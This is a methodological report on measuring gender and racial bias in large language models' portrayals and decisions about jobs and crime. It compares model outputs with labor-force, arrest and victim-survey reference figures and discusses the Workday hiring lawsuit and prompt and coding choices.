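# Measuring gender and racial bias in large language models on crime and employment

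## What a bias baseline is and what it is for

A bias baseline for a language model is a first, repeatable measurement of how the model's answers differ by gender or race. Jobs and crime are natural subjects for a baseline because there are old stereotypes about who does what in both, and governments publish figures on both that a tester can compare with the model's answers.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. The product's developer usually writes it, and the user often never sees it. Temperature sets how much chance enters each prediction. At zero, the model always takes the most probable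 next piece, so the same prompt gives much the same answer, while at higher settings the answers vary. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the task, for instance by answering that it cannot guess a criminal's race.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models a system prompt that cast them as a hiring manager. In the user prompt, they provided a job posting and one candidate's profile and asked whether to call the candidate for a phone screen, with a single word, yes or no, as the answer. They set the temperature to zero and excluded any reply that contained neither word.

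Choices such as the sampling temperature affect the measured bias. Suppose a model gives "she" a 60% chance as the pronoun for an invented teacher. At a temperature of one, about 60 in 100 teachers will be women, while at zero all of them will be.

### Bias as a measurement

In this report, "bias" means only a measured difference, without the accusation the word carries in ordinary speech. The difference may be between the results for two groups in the same test, or between a model's output and a stated outside figure, called the reference value. A difference between two groups' rates is called a gap, and it must be given with both a size and a direction, such as 2 percentage points in favor of White applicants.

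The same model output can show a small or large bias depending on the reference value, so a bias figure means little without it. If women hold 85% of the jobs in an occupation and a model makes 97 of 100 invented workers women, the model overstates women by 12 percentage points relative to their labor-force share and by 47 points relative to an equal split.

Measuring a gap does not settle whether it is unfair. Gao and colleagues hold that a hiring screener that favors either racial group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Someone who thinks employers should offset past exclusion might reject that view for gaps that favor Black applicants, even if they agree with Gao and colleagues about the size of the gap.

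"Baseline" is the more slippery word, because people use it for at least three things:

- **The first measurement in a series**, which later measurements repeat. This is the sense that "baseline" has from here on. It requires a record of the prompts, the model version, the settings and the scoring rules, since otherwise nobody can tell whether next year's model changed or the test did.
- **The figure that a result is compared with**, such as a labor-force share. "Reference value" covers this.
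- **The model before anyone has tried to correct it.** An engineer who adds an instruction to ignore race will want to know how the model answered without it.

Outsiders can rarely measure a commercial model in that uncorrected state. After initially training a model on text, companies train it further, partly to shape how it handles sensitive subjects, before releasing it to the public. A test of a commercial chatbot therefore measures the model after its maker's corrections.

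### Portrayal tests and decision tests

In a portrayal test, the tester asks a model to invent people and counts their gender and race. An employment prompt might ask for a short story about a nurse on a night shift, and a crime prompt might ask for a description of a person who has just robbed a shop, including a name, age and race. The tester might send each prompt a few hundred times. The answers don't directly affect any real person, but they can harm how readers see a group, which researchers usually call representational harm. A single story with a female nurse is unobjectionable, but millions of stories in which the nurse is always a woman or the robber always Black could cause this harm.

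In a decision test, the tester asks a model to judge a person described in the prompt and compares the outcomes between groups. Gao and colleagues ran one for employment with two candidate profiles that had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. For crime, the tester can submit the same case file twice, changing only the defendant's apparent race, and ask for a verdict each time. Here the possible harm is a lost interview or a prison sentence, which the literature calls allocative harm because it concerns who gets what.

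The two profiles form a matched pair, and the name is the cue that indicates a person's race or gender to the model. The cue can also be a pronoun, an explicit statement or a dialect. Because nothing else differs between the profiles, a consistent difference in outcomes across many pairs must come from the cue.

Decision tests have an advantage over portrayal tests because they need no statistics about the world. Each case in a pair serves as the reference value for the other. A portrayal test always needs an outside figure, and people can dispute which one to use.

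A model can stereotype people in the text it writes without discriminating in the decisions it makes, or the reverse, so measuring both harms requires both kinds of test. For example, a model might write every nurse as a woman and still treat male and female applicants for nursing jobs alike. Another might write stories with diverse characters but let applicants' names affect how it ranks their résumés.

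### What human employers do

To interpret a gap in a model's hiring decisions, we need to know whom the comparison is with. Economists had addressed this question for human employers long before language models existed, and most hiring tests for models use designs based on their work.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigned each a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name, and counted the employers who called back. White names drew 50% more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, an applicant with a White name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. Gao and colleagues put the gap at roughly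 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

The racial gap was uniform across occupations, industries and employer sizes, so a few unusual sectors did not produce it. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names, which is the standard objection to using names as a cue for race. A better résumé helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

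Newspaper ads covered many employers but provided little data on each. To find out which companies discriminate, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied repeatedly to the same 108 large firms, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, every one in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. They counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days.

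Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After controls for region, timing and other features of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. Kline and colleagues could not detect differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex, which supports the reading that employers were responding to race and gender rather than to particular names.

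The disadvantage for Black names was much smaller in the later experiment in relative terms, but only modestly smaller in percentage points. White names drew 50% more callbacks in 2004 and about 9% more contacts in the study of large firms, while the gaps were 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. Most of the contrast in relative terms comes from the base rate, since the large firms contacted applicants overall nearly three times as often as the employers in Boston and Chicago did. The same problem arises when comparing a model with a human employer, because a model that accepts almost every applicant can show only a small gap.

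Kline and colleagues found no significant average gender gap because some firms favored men, others favored women, and the two canceled out. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, spread about evenly on either side of zero. Apparel stores tended to favor women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men. Racial gaps also varied (a standard deviation of 1.9 points), but mostly in size rather than direction, and the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A model's average gender gap across many jobs can likewise be near zero even if the model favors men for some jobs and women for others.

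These experiments are the best human comparison available for hiring, but they cover only the first contact between employer and applicant. Kline and colleagues warn that such a design can miss bias that appears later in the hiring process or among applicants with other levels of qualification. The jobs they studied were entry-level, and they compared only two racial groups. Neither experiment measured how people judge suspects or defendants.

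The comparison also depends on which human figure a tester uses. Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points as the human gap from the large-firm experiment, so they describe the 2.12 points they measured for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo as larger than the human gap. But Kline and colleagues give 2.1 points as their main estimate, which is about the same as the model's gap.

A human gap is also not a standard of acceptable conduct. Kline and colleagues set out to measure differences in treatment whatever the motive, whether an employer dislikes a group or uses race as a rough guide to productivity. They note that American civil rights law generally forbids discrimination for either reason, so a model that matched the human gap exactly would reproduce unlawful treatment.

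### The Workday case

In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort job applications. Mobley alleges that he sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, according to the news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), whose article *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* draws on Reuters reporting. The plaintiffs say the tools learn what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces, and so may preserve old imbalances. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control who gets rejected.

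The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She let the case continue under the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim. In June 2026, HR Dive reported, she refused to dismiss claims under California's civil rights law. The plaintiffs asked on September 14, 2026 to proceed as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

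Workday opposed that request on November 10 and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence its AI features ever scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

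The disputed features match résumés to job postings and rank or resurface applicants, so the case concerns automated screening broadly rather than chatbots. It still shows why outside measurements are useful. Workday has tested its own products for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

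The case also shows a limit of matched pairs. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have signaled his race. A test that swapped only the name would leave the college in both versions and could find no gap, even if the software marked down everyone who went there. Disparate impact concerns outcomes for real pools of applicants, who differ in their schools, jobs and addresses as well as their names. Finding no gap on matched pairs is therefore evidence against disparate treatment, but it provides little evidence about disparate impact.

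Workday argues, in effect, that the plaintiffs' evidence lacks a reference value. The company points out that their declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is the right comparison, but in this form it is weak evidence because rejection is the usual outcome with or without AI. By the plaintiffs' count, applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every thirteen applications. Finding out whether the features made a difference would require the rejection rates for each group of applicants at both sets of employers.

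## Choosing what the answers are compared with

A decision test compares each outcome with the outcome of the matched case. A portrayal test, such as a request for a story about a nurse, has no built-in comparison, so the tester has to choose one.

The simplest choice is an equal split between groups. It needs no data, never goes out of date, and suits a tester who thinks a model's answers shouldn't link a job to one sex. For gender, an equal split usually means 50% women. For race, it depends on how many groups the tester lists. Black people's share is 50% if the list has only Black and White, and 25% if the tester adds Asian and Hispanic.

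Comparing answers with population shares accounts for the groups' sizes. Black Americans make up 13.7% of the population according to *Crime by Race*, a page on OpenCrime, which republishes FBI data. A model that drew people at random from the population would therefore make about 14 of every 100 invented Americans Black. This is the natural reference for a tester who thinks a job or a crime should carry no information about race. One weakness is that the population includes children and retired people, who hold few jobs and commit few robberies.

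The other candidates are specific to the job or crime: a group's share of the job's workers, of the people arrested for the crime, or of the offenders described by victims. People usually mean figures like these when they ask whether a model "matches reality". The employment figures come much closer to measuring reality than the crime figures do.

### Labor-force shares

The standard American source for jobs is the Current Population Survey, the government's household survey of employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it to compile a yearly table of employed people aged 16 and over in several hundred detailed occupations. The table gives the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women, White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. The 2025 edition is in the Bureau's file of annual averages, which is named after its first table, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional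 population, 1955 to date*.

| Occupation, 2025 | Workers | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 163.5 million | 47.1% | 75.7% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Registered nurses | 3.5 million | 87.3% | 70.6% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Software developers | 2.3 million | 20.3% | 51.9% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 6.1% |
| Chief executives | 1.8 million | 33.0% | 85.3% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
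| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1.4 million | 86.4% | 74.7% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 49.8% |
| Security guards and gambling surveillance officers | 1.0 million | 22.9% | 51.8% | 36.0% | 4.7% | 21.3% |

The last four columns for housekeeping cleaners add up to 145% because the survey treats Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race. A Hispanic cleaner appears in the Hispanic column and again under White, Black or Asian, most often White. In 2011, 93% of Hispanics were White, 3% were Black and 1% were Asian, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (2012).

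A tester who overlooks this can find a bias that isn't there. Suppose a model invents 100 cleaners in exactly the survey's proportions but gives each Hispanic cleaner the single label "Hispanic". If the 93% figure holds for cleaners, about 46 of the 75 White cleaners are also Hispanic, so the model labels only 28 or 29 people White. Comparing that number with the survey's White column makes an accurate model appear to under-represent White workers by about 46 percentage points. Across all jobs, the same mismatch produces a gap of almost 19 points. The Black share barely changes, because so few Hispanics are Black. Testers can avoid this error by asking the model for race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, as the survey does, or by finding a reference that counts non-Hispanic White workers separately.

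The table also doesn't break occupations down by race and sex together. It shows that 16.0% of nurses are Black and 87.3% are women, but not how many are Black women. Multiplying the two figures gives 14%, which is right only if Black nurses are as likely to be women as other nurses are. For this reason, *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which compared invented workers with the 2023 edition, left out combinations of race and sex, along with non-binary people. Another table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) does combine race and sex, but only for broad groups such as "production occupations".

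Small occupations are also a problem because the bureau gives no percentages for jobs with fewer than 50,000 workers, which rules out actors, legislators and judicial law clerks. Some figures for jobs above that threshold look unreliable too. The 2025 table lists women as 100.0% of 113,000 skincare specialists and 0.0% of 121,000 brickmasons and other masons, which probably reflects who happened to be in the sample more than the makeup of either trade. The 2025 figures also average only eleven months, because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.

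The tester also has to match the wording of the prompt to a row of the table, which can matter more than the gaps in the data. Women are 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers and 52.3% of postsecondary teachers. If the prompt asks only for "a teacher", a model that makes 80 of 100 teachers women could be accurate or far off, depending on which teachers the tester had in mind. The prompt should name the row's occupation and the country.

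### Arrest shares

The usual American source of crime data is the FBI, which collects monthly arrest counts from police agencies. The FBI's *Uniform Crime Reporting Program Data* (2026) contains the 2024 counts by age, sex and race for 44 offenses.

For 2024, OpenCrime lists 9,215 arrests for murder, 56,624 for robbery and 668,402 for drunk driving. It rounds the racial shares to the nearest ten percent. Black people account for about 60% of both murder and robbery arrests, and White people for about 40%. White people account for about 80% of drunk driving arrests, and Black people for about 20%. A rounded 60% could be anywhere from 55% to 65%, which is too coarse for a careful baseline, so testers should use the exact counts from the FBI's file.

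More precise figures are available for murder, based on what police know about offenders rather than on arrests. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in the Nation Quick Stats* reports that 56.4% of the 2024 murder offenders whose race police knew were Black and 40.8% were White. Police did not know the race of another 4,570. Of the offenders whose sex they knew, 87.6% were male.

Men make up a larger share of arrests for some crimes than for others. In OpenCrime's *US Arrest Statistics 2024*, they account for 66.4% of fraud arrests and 74.2% of drunk-driving arrests. Subtracting aggravated assault from the violent-crime total gives a figure of about 88% for murder, rape and robbery combined. A model that made every fraudster a man would therefore overstate men's share by 34 points relative to arrests, but making every murderer a man would overstate it by only about 12 points relative to known offenders.

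Arrest counts measure police activity, and most crimes never lead to an arrest. The government's victim survey estimated 642,150 robberies in 2024. Police recorded 205,952, according to OpenCrime's *42 years of FBI crime data (1979–2024)*, and made the 56,624 arrests above. That is one arrest for every eleven robberies in the survey estimate, but the ratio is rough because the three figures count victims, offenses and arrests respectively, and police can arrest two people for one robbery.

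Arrest tables leave out offenders who are never arrested. This would not distort the racial shares if offenders of every race had the same chance of arrest. Suppose instead that Black offenders commit half of all robberies, and that police make an arrest in 30% of those cases but in only 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 robberies, police would arrest 150 Black offenders and 100 others, so Black offenders would account for 60% of arrests but only 50% of robberies. An arrest table does not show these two arrest rates. The problem is worse for drunk driving, where there is often no victim to call the police and arrests depend heavily on whom officers choose to stop.

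Some agencies also send the FBI no arrest data. The 2024 arrest figures by sex come from about 14,000 agencies, while 16,419 took part in the FBI's hate crime collection that year, according to the trade publication Police1. More than 2,000 of those participating agencies are therefore probably missing from the arrest tables. If a large city where most arrestees are Black stops reporting, the Black share of arrests in the national figures falls even though nobody has behaved differently. Comparisons over time are also riskier because the FBI's change of reporting system left a gap in its national estimates for 2017 to 2020.

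The FBI also counts ethnicity separately from race, so the two sets of figures overlap. Crime in America's *We Ignore The USDOJ's Largest National Increase In Violent Crime*, a blog post, gives rounded FBI figures of 3,927,500 arrests of White people, 1,624,000 of Black people and 1,023,000 of Hispanic people, out of 5,781,000 arrests in total. If all the Hispanic arrestees are also in the White column, non-Hispanic White people account for 50% of arrests rather than 68%. For violent crime, the same subtraction lowers the White figure from 196,000 to 119,500, below the 134,500 arrests of Black people. If an agency left ethnicity blank, its Hispanic arrestees would be counted only by race.

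### Victims' reports

The National Crime Victimization Survey measures crime without relying on police records. In a normal year, interviewers ask about 240,000 people in about 150,000 households what crimes they have suffered, including crimes they never reported to the police. They also ask each victim about the offender's sex, race and Hispanic origin, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey.

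Victims' reports give a tester a second estimate of who commits robbery, with different weaknesses from arrest shares. If the two estimates agree, unequal policing is a less likely explanation for the arrest figures. If they disagree, a tester who relies on arrests alone may mistake differences in policing for differences in offending.

The survey can't replace the FBI's tables, though. It leaves out homicides because it relies on interviews with victims. Its standard categories include rape, robbery, assault, burglary and theft, but not drunk driving or fraud, so of the four crimes discussed here it helps only with robbery. It also covers crimes against people and households rather than businesses, which makes it a poor match for a prompt about a shop robbery.

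Victims can also be wrong. The Bureau of Justice Statistics notes that offenders' ages in the survey are based on the respondent's perception, and the same must be true of race when the offender is a stranger. If victims tend to misremember offenders in line with a stereotype, the reference value will reflect that stereotype.

The 2024 figures are also unusually noisy. The bureau was testing a new questionnaire on half the sample, so the published estimates are based on 109,341 people (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). Lohr (2025) notes in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that about 49% of the people selected for the survey answered, and that the published margins of error don't include any bias from nonresponse.

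Tapp and Coen report that the share of robberies that victims or others reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. It is hard to believe that reporting habits changed that much in a year. The 2024 figure also implies that about 471,000 robberies were reported to police, more than twice as many as police recorded. The racial breakdown of robbers comes from the same interviews, so a tester would do better to pool several years than to rely on 2024 alone.

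### One result, five verdicts

Suppose a tester asks a model to describe 100 robbery suspects in the United States, and it describes 30 of them as Black. The table below compares that result with five reference values. The model and the 45% for victims' reports are both invented. For a real test, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* lists population, victim-reported and arrest shares together.

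| Reference value | Black share | Verdict on 30 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 13.7% | Overstates by 16 points |
| Equal split among four groups | 25% | Overstates by 5 points |
| Arrests for all crimes | about 30% | Accurate |
| Victims' reports of robbers (invented) | 45% | Understates by 15 points |
| Arrests for robbery | 55–65% | Understates by 25 to 35 points |

Depending on the comparison figure, the same 30 suspects could support the conclusion that the model stereotypes Black people as robbers or that it understates their share of robberies. A tester who carelessly used the figure for all arrests would report no bias.

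Chance accounts for little of this. With 100 descriptions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the 5-point difference from an equal split could be due to chance. The other differences, apart from the exact match, are too large for that. Asking for 10,000 descriptions would make each comparison more precise but would not bring the results closer together.

A tester should therefore choose the reference before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards allows almost any verdict. For crime, I would also want the raw count published, so that a reader who prefers another reference can redo the subtraction.

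### Whether a model should match reality

Choosing a reference in advance does not settle which one a model should match. Van der Linden and colleagues compare their results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics table but call it "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". A statistic describes how things are, and showing that a model should reproduce them takes a further argument. Women are 33% of chief executives partly because of how companies hired and promoted people in the past. A model that makes two-thirds of its invented executives men is accurate, but it may make the imbalance look natural to readers.

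There is some evidence that such portrayals affect people. Van der Linden and colleagues build on a study of Google Image Search by Kay and colleagues, which found that skewed search results shifted participants' beliefs about the share of women in an occupation.

The same finding can support the opposite argument. If pictures and stories shape beliefs, then a model that makes half its software developers women gives readers a false impression, and perhaps makes a real imbalance harder to notice. Van der Linden and colleagues also take this worry seriously. They describe how Google's Gemini produced images of women and people of color as Nazi soldiers, after which Google admitted it had "missed the mark" and suspended the tool. A subtler example they give is a boardroom in which nearly all the executives are women of color, which is possible but very rare.

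The Gemini case is weaker support for matching labor-force shares than it may seem. Those images were wrong about a specific historical group, whereas a story about one female software developer can be accurate whatever share of developers are women. Whether the answers should match real shares depends largely on how the text will be used. A company that asks a model for typical customers needs them to resemble its real customers, because a balanced set could lead it to design the wrong product, but the author of a children's book about jobs doesn't need characters who match the workforce.

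The two sides disagree only when a model's result falls between the labor-force share and an equal split. If a model makes all of its nurses women, it is 13 points above the labor-force share and 50 points above an equal split, so it fails by both standards. A model that makes 70% of its nurses women has 17 points too few women by the labor-force standard and 20 points too many by the equal-split standard. Stereotype exaggeration is therefore the safest finding to report for gender, because the tester doesn't have to settle the dispute first.

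It is also consistent to want models to match reality for jobs but not for crime. The employment table counts workers fairly directly, but the crime figures depend on police decisions or victims' memories, so a model that "matched reality" on robbery would be matching one of those. Even a perfect statistic about robbers would not show whether a particular defendant was guilty. In a decision test, the matched case remains the right reference however large the real difference between groups is.

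### Stereotype bias and deviation bias

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two biases that a portrayal test can measure. Stereotype bias is a model's consistent association of a trait with a group, which a tester can detect by comparing groups with each other. Deviation bias is the difference between the model's output and real-world proportions, so measuring it requires outside data on those proportions.

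They argue that testers need real-world figures to tell whether an association reflects an actual difference between groups, but that testers who use only those figures may approve a model for reproducing an unfair society.

They prompted four models to invent profiles of people of a stated race, gender or age, and recorded traits such as political affiliation. When the prompt stated race, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made at least 92% of people in every racial group liberal, which shows almost no stereotype bias by race but a large deviation from the American public. Cohere's Command R+ made 60% of White people conservative, compared with 16% of Hispanic, 2% of Asian and no Black people, which is a strong association between race and politics.

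The reverse can happen with jobs. A model that makes 87% of nurses and 20% of software developers women has no deviation bias against the 2025 labor-force shares, but it still links gender to occupation, with a 67-point difference between the two jobs. Whether that link is a fault depends on whether a model should reflect reality, which is disputed. Using both measurements shows which part of the result is in dispute.

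The right reference value also depends on whether the prompt names the group or the occupation. Wang and colleagues name a group and ask for traits, including an occupation, whereas a prompt for a story about a nurse names the occupation and lets the model choose the group. A tester using the nurse prompt should compare the share of women in the stories with 87%, the share of registered nurses who are women. A tester who asks the model to invent a working woman and give her a job should instead compare the share of nurses with about 4%, because that is the share of employed women who are registered nurses.

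## Testing whom a model portrays: prompts, coding and scores

After choosing a reference value, a tester picks the jobs and offenses for the portrayal test, writes the prompt, collects the answers, records the gender and race of each invented person, and turns the counts into scores. A poor choice at any step can create a gap that has little to do with the model, and readers who see only the final score will rarely notice.

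### Choosing jobs and offenses

The test should include jobs held almost entirely by women, jobs held almost entirely by men, and several in between. Suppose a tester uses only jobs in which about 90% of workers are women, and the model makes 97% of the invented workers women. The model may be exaggerating the stereotype, or it may overrepresent women in every job. Adding mostly male jobs separates these explanations, because the model will produce too few women in those jobs if it exaggerates stereotypes and too many if it overrepresents women throughout.

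Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, started from 284 job titles and removed entries that weren't ordinary jobs, such as "retiree" and "mobster". They kept the 84 that were common enough in the training data of OLMo 3, the open model they studied, sorted them by the share of women, and drew 15 from across the list. They also used preliminary results from the same model to deliberately include some mostly male jobs that it tended to assign to women. They acknowledge that this may overrepresent jobs with a skew toward women. For a baseline, the tester should fix the list before seeing any answers, because otherwise the average gap depends partly on which jobs the tester found interesting.

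Some job titles also have no good match in the labor-force table. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "entrepreneur" with the row "Managers, all other". Dropping such a title is usually easier than defending the match.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used 106 jobs and added people's ratings of how male or female each job is as a second reference value. The ratings come from a 2003 study and run from 1 to 7. The paper converts them to percentages as (rating − 1) / 6, so a 4 becomes 50% men and a 7 becomes 100%. Having both reference values lets a tester check whether a model follows the workforce or popular beliefs about it. The conversion is only a convention, though. Someone who rated a job 6 didn't necessarily believe that 83% of its workers were men, so the ratings are safer for ranking jobs than for measuring gaps in percentage points.

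A wide range of demographic shares is harder to cover with offenses than with occupations. None of the offenses in the last section is mostly female the way nursing is, although their racial shares vary more than their gender shares. With so few offenses, reporting each one separately is better than relying on an average or a fitted line.

### Stories and profiles

The tester can ask for an open story or a structured profile with labeled fields. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked for a profile of a worker in a given job "in the United States" and had the model fill in name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography.

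Profiles are easy to count because gender and ethnicity always appear in the same place, which is how the team could handle more than 1.5 million of them. But the model has to supply a label even where it would have left race out of ordinary writing, so profiles can't show how often it brings up race on its own. The order of the fields may also matter, because once a model has written "Maria" in the name field, that name largely determines the gender field and perhaps the ethnicity field.

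Open-ended stories are closer to what people ask chatbots to write, and they show which details a model includes without being asked. But a 500-word story can easily leave out the main character's race, and the omissions may not be random. Suppose a model mentions race in only 20 of 100 stories about robbers, and 12 of those 20 robbers are Black. Black characters then make up 60% of the robbers whose race is stated. If the model tends to leave race out when the robber is implicitly White, 60% is far too high an estimate for all 100 stories. It is also useful to know whether a model mentions race only for some groups, which only open-ended stories can reveal.

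Some designs fall in between. Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a story and the main character's full name, which is usually enough to code gender without the prompt mentioning it. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a story but invited the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". A sensible baseline might use named stories for gender and profiles for race, then compare the gender shares from the two designs. If the shares differ a lot, the form of the request is affecting the result.

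### How wording steers the answer

Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, tested portrayals of both workers and offenders. For jobs, they asked for "an inspiring story" because they wanted rich detail. Inspiring stories are often about people who overcome obstacles, so the word may also have made the models more likely to portray a chief executive or a software engineer as a woman. Every job prompt contained the word, so the results can't show how much it mattered.

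In the tests by Gadhia and colleagues, some prompts described a worker with a university degree and others a worker without one. Mentioning a degree doubled the odds that the model wrote about a woman. For a job that would otherwise be evenly split, this would raise the share of women from 50% to 67%.

If the reference value is national, the prompt has to name the country, which may not be neutral either. The phrase "in the United States" might steer a model toward American discussions of race, but a prompt that doesn't match the reference value is a worse problem.

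The crime prompt that Mirza and colleagues used is more troubling. They asked the model for a story about a person who had committed a given crime and said that race, ethnicity, age and gender should not play a role. They then asked it to mention these traits anyway "so that my government can help them". Asking outright ensures that there is something to code. But the disclaimer suggests that the request is about discrimination, and the stated reason presents the offender as someone in need of help, which could push the model toward groups it associates with disadvantage. To find out whether these elements affect the results, a tester would have to remove one at a time and rerun the test.

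The best evidence on the effect of naming the sensitive subject in a prompt concerns gender. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models sentences about people with physical attributes such as long hair and measured how likely each pronoun was to follow. They also changed the prompts to mention gender or include test-style instructions. Both changes made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

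To measure the size of such a shift, they took the change in each pronoun's share, ignored the signs, added the changes up and halved the total:

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If one wording gives 60% "he", 30% "she" and 10% "they", and another gives 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance between them is half of 20 + 0 + 20, or 20 points. The same formula works for race, with one term for each group. Most of the models averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very large distance. This is partly to be expected, because some of the prompts replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun", which changes the question as well as its tone. The result is still a reason to use prompts that never mention gender, like the one that asks only for a full name.

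Prompts can also mix up the effects of the job and the words around it. If the nurse prompt mentions kindness and the builder prompt mentions strength, nobody can tell whether the job or the extra word determined the gender. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, avoid this with their OccuGender benchmark. They wrote 50 templates without any particular job in mind, combined every template with every job, and averaged the results. In half of the templates, they ask for the person's gender directly. In the other half, they ask for something else, such as an account of the last time the model met a plumber, and take the gender from the pronoun the model uses.

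### Collecting the answers

Each request should go into a new conversation, because if earlier stories are included, the model may vary or repeat their characters. In the storytelling study, Chen and colleagues used 75 separate sessions for each job and model. Mirza and colleagues collected 100 stories for each, and van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles (1,000 for one model). The corresponding margins of error are at most about 11, 10 and 1 percentage points. A hundred stories are enough to detect the large gaps common in portrayal tests, but not to track small changes between model versions.

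The temperature has to be above zero for the stories to vary. Most testers use the default setting because it is what most users get. Gadhia and colleagues tried four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0 and found that each increase of about 0.3 cut the odds of a female character by 29%.

### Coding gender and race

In a profile, coding gender means reading a field. In a story, counting pronouns often fails because other characters have pronouns too and some stories are in the first person. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of the stories in which they had specified the character's gender were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German prompts, reports the same problem. It also reports that models asked to describe a computer scientist sometimes listed the qualities of a good one instead of inventing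 a person. The remedy for first-person stories was to ask for the third person. A tester can avoid general descriptions by asking for one specific, named individual.

Names are a much better guide to a character's gender than to their race. Chen and colleagues extracted the main character's name and used a program to estimate how likely it was to belong to a man or a woman, leaving out names that were almost evenly split. They then labeled 3,000 stories by hand and found that the program was right 98.77% of the time. To signal race in their job applications, Kline and colleagues had to select distinctive names, but a model's stories may use names like Sarah Johnson, which don't clearly indicate race.

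The third method is to have a language model read each story and report the character's gender. The model can use titles, family roles and other clues, but testers have to check its accuracy. Gadhia and colleagues tested their coding model on 9,600 stories for which the prompt had specified the gender. The model agreed with the prompt in 90.5% of cases, answered "none" in 4.0% and gave the other gender in 5.5%. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because the model that wrote the stories ignored the specified gender.

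An error rate of 5.5% matters most for jobs in which the model writes almost only men or almost only women. If the coder mislabels men and women equally often, a job for which the model writes only one gender will appear to have about 6% of the other. The coder's errors therefore make a model that exaggerates stereotypes look less stereotyped than it is. People should check a sample of each job's stories, including difficult ones. Ideally, two people would label the sample separately before discussing their disagreements, as two annotators did for *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), a test of whether models endorse stereotypes.

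Mirza and colleagues had the same four models write the stories and code them. People also reviewed the gender labels. Using several models as coders guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against a stereotype they all share.

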